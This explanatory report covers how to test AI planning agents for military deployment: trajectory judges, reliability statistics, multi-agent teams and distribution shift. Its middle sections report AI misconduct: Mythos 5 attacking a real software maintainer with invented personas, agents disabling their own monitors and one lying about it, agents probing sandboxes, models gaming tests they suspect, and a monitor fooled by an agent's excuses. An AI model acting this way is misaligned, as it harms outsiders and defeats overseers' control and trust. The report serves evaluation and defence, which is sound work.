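Both studies tested models' written answers, not an agent making eighty tool calls with stale files and a failing map service. Their results can help a brigade reject a weak model, but they are less useful for judging the finished agent.

Who runs the test matters too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard benchmarks for AI and should replace vendor-led pilots with tests it leads, starting before it awards a contract. The memo points out that outside companies cannot fully reproduce classified threats or the unusual cases known to military specialists. Vendors also have an interest in choosing tasks that suit their products.

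Scale AI, which made MA-Bench, is also developing AI products for the US commands in the Pacific and Europe, according to the memo. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released their scenarios, requirements, briefs and verdicts, which lets outsiders check the results but also lets developers train future models on the answers. A secret government test set would avoid that problem, though outsiders could not check its quality. The Pentagon probably needs both public and secret test sets. Vendors' own scores are best used to decide which products deserve a proper test.

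### Grading the trajectory

An agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method. Suppose the invented brigade agent proposes a fuel delivery using yesterday's stock report, without looking for today's. If the company's stock has not changed in the test, the proposal is correct and gets full marks. In a battle, the same shortcut could leave the company without fuel.

To catch this, testers have to grade the trajectory as well as the answer. At 200 proposals a day, with dozens of steps in each, people can read only a small share, so testers increasingly use AI judges, language models that read the record of a run and grade it against written criteria.

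Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what such judges miss. He simulated a customer-support desk, took correct runs and inserted one fault into a copy of each, such as issuing the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. Many of these faults left the final reply unchanged. In those cases, a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

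Mohammadi then showed the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. When he added one of four invented promises to the end of a run, it always caught one of the four and almost never caught the other three. A smaller model flagged every correct run as faulty. So before relying on a judge, testers should try it on runs with known faults and on the same runs without them.

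Stronger judges can do well, but accuracy also depends on the type of question. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared a more capable model with human experts on 50 sampled turns of agents' work, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.85 against the experts, who scored 0.87 among themselves. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, the judge made no errors about simple actions such as taps but erred 13 to 16% of the time on questions such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. A brigade could probably trust a good judge to confirm that the agent had opened the fuel ledger, but less so to confirm that the agent had understood it.

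Military planning may be harder to judge because the experts disagree. The four planners who checked MA-Bench's grading reached an agreement of only 0.42 on a related measure, which shows that two competent officers may grade the same brief quite differently. The AI judge agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring. Agreement was lowest on the most harmful mistakes, partly because of confusing wording that the researchers later corrected.

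Fixed rules are not an easy substitute. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025), in which experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent trajectories, found that rule-based grading tended to miss successes. Richard and colleagues note that none of the AI judges in that study did well on every type of task, although models have improved since. They also cite evidence that rewording the criteria without changing their meaning can change a judge's verdicts, and conclude that AI judges suit exploration and triage better than certification. The brigade could use a judge to pick out suspicious trajectories while officers grade a random sample of the rest, including ones the judge passed.

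Long trajectories also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its failures are independent and it never recovers from one, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605) and the 80-step planning example about 45% of the time. Real agents often notice an error and try again. If the agent repaired nine errors in ten, it would complete the 50-step task about 95% of the time. Recovery can therefore matter more than a small gain in accuracy at each step. Testers can measure recovery by breaking a tool halfway through a run.

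### Running the same task again

An agent that completes a task once may fail the same task the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA tests general research and file work, while τ-bench simulates customer service. They found that over 24 months, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the more structured τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

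One measure of outcome consistency scores a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, so the score doesn't measure quality. A brigade may prefer an agent that fails the same tasks every time to one that fails unpredictably, because the staff can learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

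An agent's reported success rate can depend heavily on how the vendor counts repeated runs. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is above 99.9%, but the chance that all five succeed is about 33%. The first number suits a programmer who can try five times and keep the version that works. The second number, or the plain 80%, is more relevant to an officer who gets one plan and cannot quickly tell whether it is good.

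Most agents still performed well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail or changed data formats. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning affected many agents more. Two brigade officers could ask for the same resupply in different words and get proposals of different quality, so a test should include requests worded by several real officers. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

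These results cover two civilian benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and models released up to mid-2026. A newer model in a well-built agent might do better. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The same agents were significantly more accurate on the corrected set.

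### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the brigade adds a claim about severe failures, meaning proposals that could lead to deaths if an officer accepted them. As with the contradicted facts, 300 independent trials without a failure would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 1%. This limit is called the 95% upper bound, and when there are no failures it is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

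At 200 proposals a day, a rate of 1% would mean two severe failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials without a severe failure cannot rule out 1%. To support a claim of no more than 1 in 1,000, or one severe failure every five days, the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total. The same limit applies to Mohammadi's judge, which raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, on a slightly stricter two-sided calculation. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained faults, nearly half of the judge's alarms could be false.

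Testers rarely have 300 separate scenarios, so their trials are seldom independent. They might instead run ten scenarios 30 times each. Runs of the same scenario tend to go well or badly together because they share the same map, reports and pitfalls. If the correlation between runs of one scenario is 0.2, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2, or 6.8. The 300 runs are then equivalent to only about 44 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 7%, or roughly 13 severe failures a day.

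More runs of the same scenarios add little precision. With that correlation, even a million runs of the ten scenarios would give no more information than 50 independent trials. New scenarios help much more, but experts have to write them. MA-Bench has over a thousand graded briefs but only ten scenarios, so its scores have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. That is too wide to separate models with similar scores.

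The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the bound depends heavily on it. At 0.05, the same runs would count as about 122 independent trials, and the bound would be near 2.4%. Testers who have seen no severe failures cannot estimate how correlated such failures are, but they can look at how milder errors cluster and use a cautious figure. Even a sound bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and only if the agent behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

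### Agents working in teams

Suppose the brigade splits the planning job among several agents. One schedules a 06:00 fuel delivery to a company at a crossroads. Another schedules the same company to move across the river at 05:00. Both proposals follow the rules and cite accurate reports, and an officer who checked either one alone would be right to accept it. If both are carried out, the fuel will arrive on the side of the river that the company left an hour earlier.

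In an ordinary staff, the logistics and operations officers would probably discover the clash when they talked. Richard and colleagues point out that this check is lost when a coordinating agent merges the plans instead. An error can also come to seem more certain as it passes from agent to agent. One agent's guess that a company "probably has fuel for a day" may reach the next agent without the "probably".

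Adding an agent to check the others may help less than it seems to if all the agents use the same underlying model, because they may all miss the same error. Using different models reduces this risk but gives testers more combinations to examine.

The way agents are connected can matter as much as which model they use, according to research that Richard and colleagues review. They also cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. One good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how well a team performs, so testers need to run the whole team repeatedly and test it again when someone adds an agent or changes the connections. For the fuel clash, they could also require each agent to list the positions, times and vehicles that its plan assumes, and have ordinary software compare the lists. This would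 catch contradictions between listed assumptions, but not those involving assumptions an agent failed to list.

The closest public military example is MASH, a May 2026 successor to DASH that linked tools from different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that in each simulation, one tool identified and categorised possible entities, a second matched capabilities to them, and a third generated courses of action. If each tool were right 90% of the time and any error made the final result wrong, the chain would be right about 73% of the time.

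Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the tools exchanged data successfully. An operator said his team finished five or six tasks with the tools in about the time one had taken a week earlier, though the team's week of practice may explain part of the gain. Neither account gives the share of the chain's final plans that were viable.

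## Judging whether the agent will behave in the field as it did in tests

An agent can be good at its job and still do it in ways its commander would forbid. Suppose a company urgently asks the invented brigade agent for fuel, and the only stock within reach is reserved for a medical unit. One version of the agent reports that it has no workable proposal. Another describes the medical unit's fuel as surplus and proposes moving it. The second version would score better in a test of the brigade's claim that 95 in 100 urgent requests lead to a workable proposal.

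*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also distinguishes capability tests from alignment tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which the institute considers a much harder scientific problem. Tests that never give an agent a reason to break a rule reveal little about whether it would.

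### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

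According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), but the conditions were unusual. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution, which probably pushed it towards forbidden ones. It also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, partly because the testers had not thought a model with alignment training would need that instruction.

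In pursuing its assigned goal, the agent used means that nobody had thought to rule out. A planning agent could do the same, although this was not a military deployment and breaking into a network is very different from planning fuel deliveries.

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by adding up to 16 statements to a summary of the agent's work up to the attack. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. The researchers then let the agent continue, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world.

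With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. So facts about the target made no visible difference, while a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A brigade should therefore write down its prohibitions, even those that seem obvious. It should also enforce them in software, because the model still continued the attack in 12% of runs with the prohibition in place.

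The researchers also questioned the model directly. After about four of the added statements, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. A tester who only interviewed the agent would have passed it. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

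Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning". It gave many invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, such as his use of AI coding tools, and the researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking he was real. They think training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

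### Evaluation awareness

The same researchers gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises that could lead an agent to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
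| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back on the grounds that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly did so on the grounds that it would fail. GPT-5.5 might therefore have scored differently with an easier target.

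Anthropic's newer models (Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1) did far better than Mythos 5. They may be better behaved, but they were also much more likely to reason that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it does not suspect one.

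An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can have a large effect on its test score. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of test runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The testers will measure a misconduct rate of 1%. If the agent never suspects a test in the field, the rate there will be 5%. At 200 proposals a day, the brigade would get an average of ten bad proposals a day instead of the two it expected.

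A model may also conclude that its surroundings are fake without considering whether anyone is judging its conduct. This can distort the score in the opposite direction, because the model may do things in a supposed simulation that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its score of 32% is hard to interpret.

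Dismissing such results would be risky, though, because models sometimes judge real work to be simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September 2026 addendum to the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If the brigade agent made that mistake in 0.76% of its 200 daily proposals, it would treat one or two real proposals a day as simulated. Armies also run exercises designed to look like war, so a military agent may have more reason than an office agent to confuse the two.

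Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or by asking it afterwards what the task was for. For Mythos 5, the first method gave a rate of 2% and the second 45%. Part of the difference may arise because asking about the task's purpose prompts the model to think about tests. Neither method can detect suspicion that the model does not put into words.

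Misconduct rates also depend heavily on the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models reached real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The British test found rates of 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 came out worst in both tests, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

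A replay of the British incident supports the same conclusion. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the agent from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 involved ordinary programming work inside the company. In the first, an agent had been told earlier not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat. It took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In the second, an agent removed a monitor while adapting a program to match an existing one, then falsely told the user it had not.

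The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* names the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and quotes OpenAI's finding that they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" safeguards. Both models had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they had not overlooked them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

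OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the model was too eager to complete its task. The company is also testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for excuses to do so, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Neither case was a military deployment, and the press accounts do not give the number of similar jobs that went well, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often such behavior occurs.

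Many military orders could lead to the same mistake. A brigade commander might order the headquarters to transmit nothing overnight, so that the enemy cannot locate it by its radio signals. An officer would understand that this does not apply to a log kept on a computer inside the headquarters, but an agent might decide that it does and stop recording its own errors. Testers can check for this by giving the agent routine orders that a literal reader could apply to a safeguard. Engineers can reduce the danger by running the log under an account that the agent cannot change.

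### Breaking rules to reach a target

Researchers have also tested agents under ordinary pressure to deliver results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that the agent could meet by breaking a rule. Each scenario had one version that instructed the agent to achieve the result and another that only gave it an incentive to do so. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with most models between 30% and 50%. Newer models have since replaced those 12, but the range shows how widely violation rates can vary between models.

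In a newer assessment, from September, Anthropic gave agents software, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their isolated workspace. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the problem also occurs in agents that have not been told to attack anything, and developers can reduce it. In an earlier business simulation, another Anthropic model, Fable 5, described fixing prices with competitors as unethical and then justified doing it.

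Anthropic also found milder versions in training. In roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage, a model recognised a constraint and then justified bypassing it. For Mythos 5, the most common justification was that the tests would not check for compliance. An agent with that habit might obey only the rules that the brigade's software enforces.

Other tests have found less to worry about. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. Such sabotage would mean working against the assigned task, whereas the agents in Anthropic's incidents pursued the assigned task too hard, and the company found no evidence of any other goal. On this evidence, a brigade that assigns an agent to find fuel should worry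 first that the agent will pursue the task too hard, not that it will sabotage it.

It is fairly easy to test whether an agent reports that a task has no permitted solution. Testers could write 50 supply requests that cannot be met within the rules and count how often the agent says so. It could fail by using reserved stock, inventing a delivery or reclassifying a closed road as passable. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in the incidents.

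### Drift from the assigned goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually moves away from its goal without any single decision to abandon it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated investment firm, then exposed them to competing objectives over long runs. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but every model drifted to some extent.

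Newer models resist this pressure better, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them drifted after researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. If a brigade replaces the model behind its agent halfway through a campaign, the new model might pass every test from a clean start and then drift as its predecessor did once it reads the stored notes.

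Something similar happened in the British incident, where one agent left public messages and instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Automatic summaries can carry errors forward too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work wrongly described real people and things as simulated, and they had to correct it before their replay. Even after the correction, the model became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

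A test that starts every run with an empty memory would miss all of this. The brigade's testers should run the agent for several simulated days, let it keep its notes, and repeat some early requests near the end. They should also start some runs with notes that contain a plausible mistake, such as still listing a temporary fuel priority that expired the day before.

### Language models in crisis wargames

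Agents that offer options to senior commanders might also tend to favour escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, put copies of a model in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 turns, with moves that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, escalated to some degree and in ways that were hard to predict. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons.

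In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model could bluff by announcing one intention and acting on another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on the opponent's homeland were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way.

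GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that the model was cautious.

A 95% rate in these games can't predict how often an agent would recommend escalation to a commander, because the games differ greatly from work in a real headquarters. The models played heads of state, whereas a staff agent drafts options for people who can reject them. The games also listed nuclear weapons among the possible moves, and a model may treat an obvious game as fiction.

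But games can still show how a model's choices differ from people's. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall approach, but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the scenario. Those models are old too, but the same method can be used on new ones. Testers can find the conditions that change an agent's advice, such as a deadline, and then see whether officers working with the agent notice the change. An officer's power to reject a plan offers less protection if every option the agent proposes is aggressive.

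The invented brigade agent may not propose attacks at all, so these findings matter less for it than for projects such as Agent Network.

### Narrowing the gap between tests and use

The most direct remedy is to make the tests more realistic. The brigade's testers could feed the agent complete records from past exercises, with the original typing errors, delays and routine messages, and insert a temptation only occasionally. A scenario in which every message leads towards a moral dilemma is easy to recognise as a test. Anthropic mentions a similar giveaway in its own simulations, where a language model wrote the messages supposedly from people, and they read that way. Even in a more realistic test, a capable model may notice details that the testers missed. Realism also makes containment more important. The British testers, for example, gave their agents real internet access partly to make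 the tests realistic.

Testers can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with logs of its real work. They could take a month of office use or field exercises, match those tasks with similar test tasks, and count how often the agent skipped a check, worked around a refusal or mentioned a test in each set. A large difference would suggest that the test scores do not carry over. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the worst behaviour is rare and a quiet month contains few situations likely to prompt it. Log searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a further set that contained a fourth incident. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

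A third source of evidence is the agent's internal reasoning, which a second model can check for signs of trouble. Anthropic tested such a monitor on the incident in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. With access to the reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's excuses. It flagged about 50% when shown only the instructions, actions and results. But in another incident, the monitor probably succeeded only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it, so always removing the reasoning would lose useful evidence. Testers could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review cases where the results differ.

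Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside the model instead of its words. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 and found weak signs that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Such signs are useful leads for investigators, but too uncertain a basis for deciding whether an agent is fit to field. A military buyer may not be able to use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models rarely give customers.

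## Estimating how far the theatre differs from the tests

An agent that behaves exactly as it did in testing can still perform much worse in a theatre, because it meets different situations there. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The brigade's testers can't prevent it, but they can estimate how much some of it will reduce the agent's performance and find out where they have no basis for an estimate.

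### How situations change

Sometimes the agent meets the same kinds of input in different proportions, while the right response to each stays the same. This is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A military equivalent is a recogniser that learned from desert footage and is then used in a jungle. The invented brigade agent would face the same problem if its testers gave it mostly complete, punctual reports and it then received more late and garbled ones in war.

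In a concept shift, the same input calls for a different response. A recogniser may have learned to label Soviet-designed tanks as hostile, but in Ukraine both armies use them. The brigade agent could make a similar mistake when a company misses a report. In an exercise, the company has probably just forgotten to send it, so the agent can reasonably propose the usual fuel delivery. In battle, the company may be hiding its position, or the enemy may have overrun it. Testing the agent on reports from more exercises would not reveal the problem, because a missed report is harmless in all of them.

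A theatre can also contain something new. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) discusses classes of object that first appear after training. An image recogniser that has no label for a new armoured vehicle must either miss it or mislabel it. The brigade agent might receive its first report of drones dropping mines on a road that engineers had cleared that morning. It could interpret the report correctly and still treat other cleared roads as safe, because cleared roads stayed clear in all its tests.

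Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for a change in how common the existing classes are. If a vendor reports that its product copes with label shift, the buyer should ask which of the two changes the vendor tested.

### What a different mix costs

A change of mix is the easiest kind of shift to calculate. Suppose the brigade's testers sort the agent's work into three conditions: normal reports, interrupted reports, and reports that someone has deliberately falsified. They count a proposal as wrong if an officer who knew the true situation would reject it. The expected error rate is then a weighted sum:

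expected error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

Each p is the share of proposals made in one condition, and each e is the error rate in that condition. The table uses invented figures and the brigade's 200 proposals a day.

| Condition | Error rate | Share in tests | Share in theatre | Wrong per day at test mix | Wrong per day at theatre mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reports | 3% | 90% | 50% | 5.4 | 3 |
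| Interrupted reports | 15% | 9% | 30% | 2.7 | 9 |
| Deliberately false reports | 40% | 1% | 20% | 0.8 | 16 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 8.9 | 28 |

The overall error rate is 4.45% in the tests and 14% in the theatre. The brigade therefore gets 28 wrong proposals a day instead of about nine, even though the agent is no worse in any condition. More than half of the 28 come from a condition that made up only 1% of the tests.

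The error rate depends heavily on the share of false reports, which the brigade probably knows least about because the enemy largely controls it. The testers can consult records of past exercises and campaigns and ask intelligence officers for an estimate, but they should calculate a range of error rates. If interrupted reports stay at 30% and false ones make up 10% to 30%, the error rate ranges from 10.3% to 17.7%, or about 21 to 35 wrong proposals a day.

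The formula also assumes that the error rate within each condition is the same in the theatre as in the tests. This would be wrong if silence meant something different there, or if the enemy wrote more convincing lies than the testers did.

### Bounds, and conditions that nobody tested

Testers who know how the mix of conditions has changed, but not the error rate in each condition, can still set an upper limit on how much the overall error rate could rise. They first calculate the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each condition's share. For the brigade this is ½ × (40 + 21 + 19), or 40 percentage points, so 40 in every 100 test cases would have to move to another condition to match the theatre mix.

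If error rates within each condition stay the same, the overall error rate cannot change by more than this distance. At worst, the agent would handle all the moved cases correctly before the change and wrongly afterwards. The real gap is 9.55 points, less than a quarter of the 40-point bound, because the agent's error rates range from 3% to 40% rather than from 0% to 100%. Testers who knew that range could multiply the distance, 0.40, by the 37-point spread to get a tighter bound of 14.8 points. This still exceeds the real gap because about half the moved cases go to interrupted reports, which the agent handles much better than false ones. Testers who have all three error rates should use the weighted sum instead.

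Definitions of the distance also vary. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) omits the factor of one half, which would put the brigade's two mixes 80 points apart. Neither definition accounts for changes of meaning. A standard bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) has a separate term for these changes, but testers can't calculate that term from the mix alone.

Suppose the tests contained no false reports. The testers know that normal and interrupted reports will contribute 1.5 and 4.5 percentage points to the theatre error rate, a total of 6. But they don't know how many of the 20% of proposals based on false reports will be wrong. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 26%, or 12 to 52 wrong proposals a day. More tests with normal reports would not narrow that range. An experienced officer may have good reasons to expect a figure near the middle, but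 the assurance case should present that as the officer's judgement, not a test result.

Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that whenever the new environment contains inputs with no counterpart in the original data, the usual measure of how much the correct answers have changed for the same inputs can take any value. Bounds that include this measure become loose and cannot be estimated from samples. Chen and Xia instead match similar cases from the two environments and compare their correct answers.

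This method produces a usable number, but it needs labelled cases from the theatre, which the brigade may not have before it fields the agent. It also assumes that the model's output changes gradually as the input changes, which is doubtful for agents whose results can change when someone merely rewords an instruction. Chen and Xia tried the method on enzyme data, coloured digits and pictures in different styles, not on agents.

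### Evidence from image recognition in the field

The best public figures on distribution shift in military AI come from narrow image-recognition systems, and most are several years old. A brigade can't use them to predict how a language-model agent will perform, but they show how far performance can fall when conditions differ from the tests.

In 2021, the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program on data from a sensor it had not been trained on. The training data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, while the new sensor viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but 90% confident, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data. The article doesn't say how many images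 were used, so the 25% is a rough figure, but the changes in viewing angle and number of missiles were small compared with those a war would bring.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the project's first algorithm recognised people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East in late 2017. But according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, early algorithms labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses and trees in Afghanistan as people. Even after the software improved, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

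Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell further in the war in Ukraine, to between 10% and 30%, and that the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish a working tank from one that had lost its turret. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had vendors retrain the algorithms. Scores began to recover, but this took time that a force may not have in the first days of a war. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

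None of these accounts explains exactly how the scores were calculated, which matters because a recogniser can either miss real objects or report objects that aren't there. According to the review of Manson's book, Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give analysts 1,000 false detections to reject, however many real tanks the software found.

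*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that, in tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time as of 2024, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. The human figure is valuable because Maven's developers had long struggled to judge their algorithms without a human baseline.

In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry still described the 60% as the latest public figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, has made a more favourable but vaguer claim. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improvements that bring the programme's models up to or beyond human performance among the programme's successes, but gives no figures or test conditions. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), the agency's director at the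 time, gave numbers for users and processing speed but not for accuracy. The models may well have improved a great deal since 2024, but outsiders can't tell by how much or where.

The Army has set a goal for a different system, an AI tool for sorting battlefield data that it tried in an exercise in Europe. *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* (2026) reports that one milestone would be 90 to 95% agreement with humans on 100 target sets. Agreement is different from accuracy. If the humans were right 84% of the time, as in the 18th Airborne Corps tests, a tool that agreed with them in 95% of cases could be right between 79% and 89% of the time.

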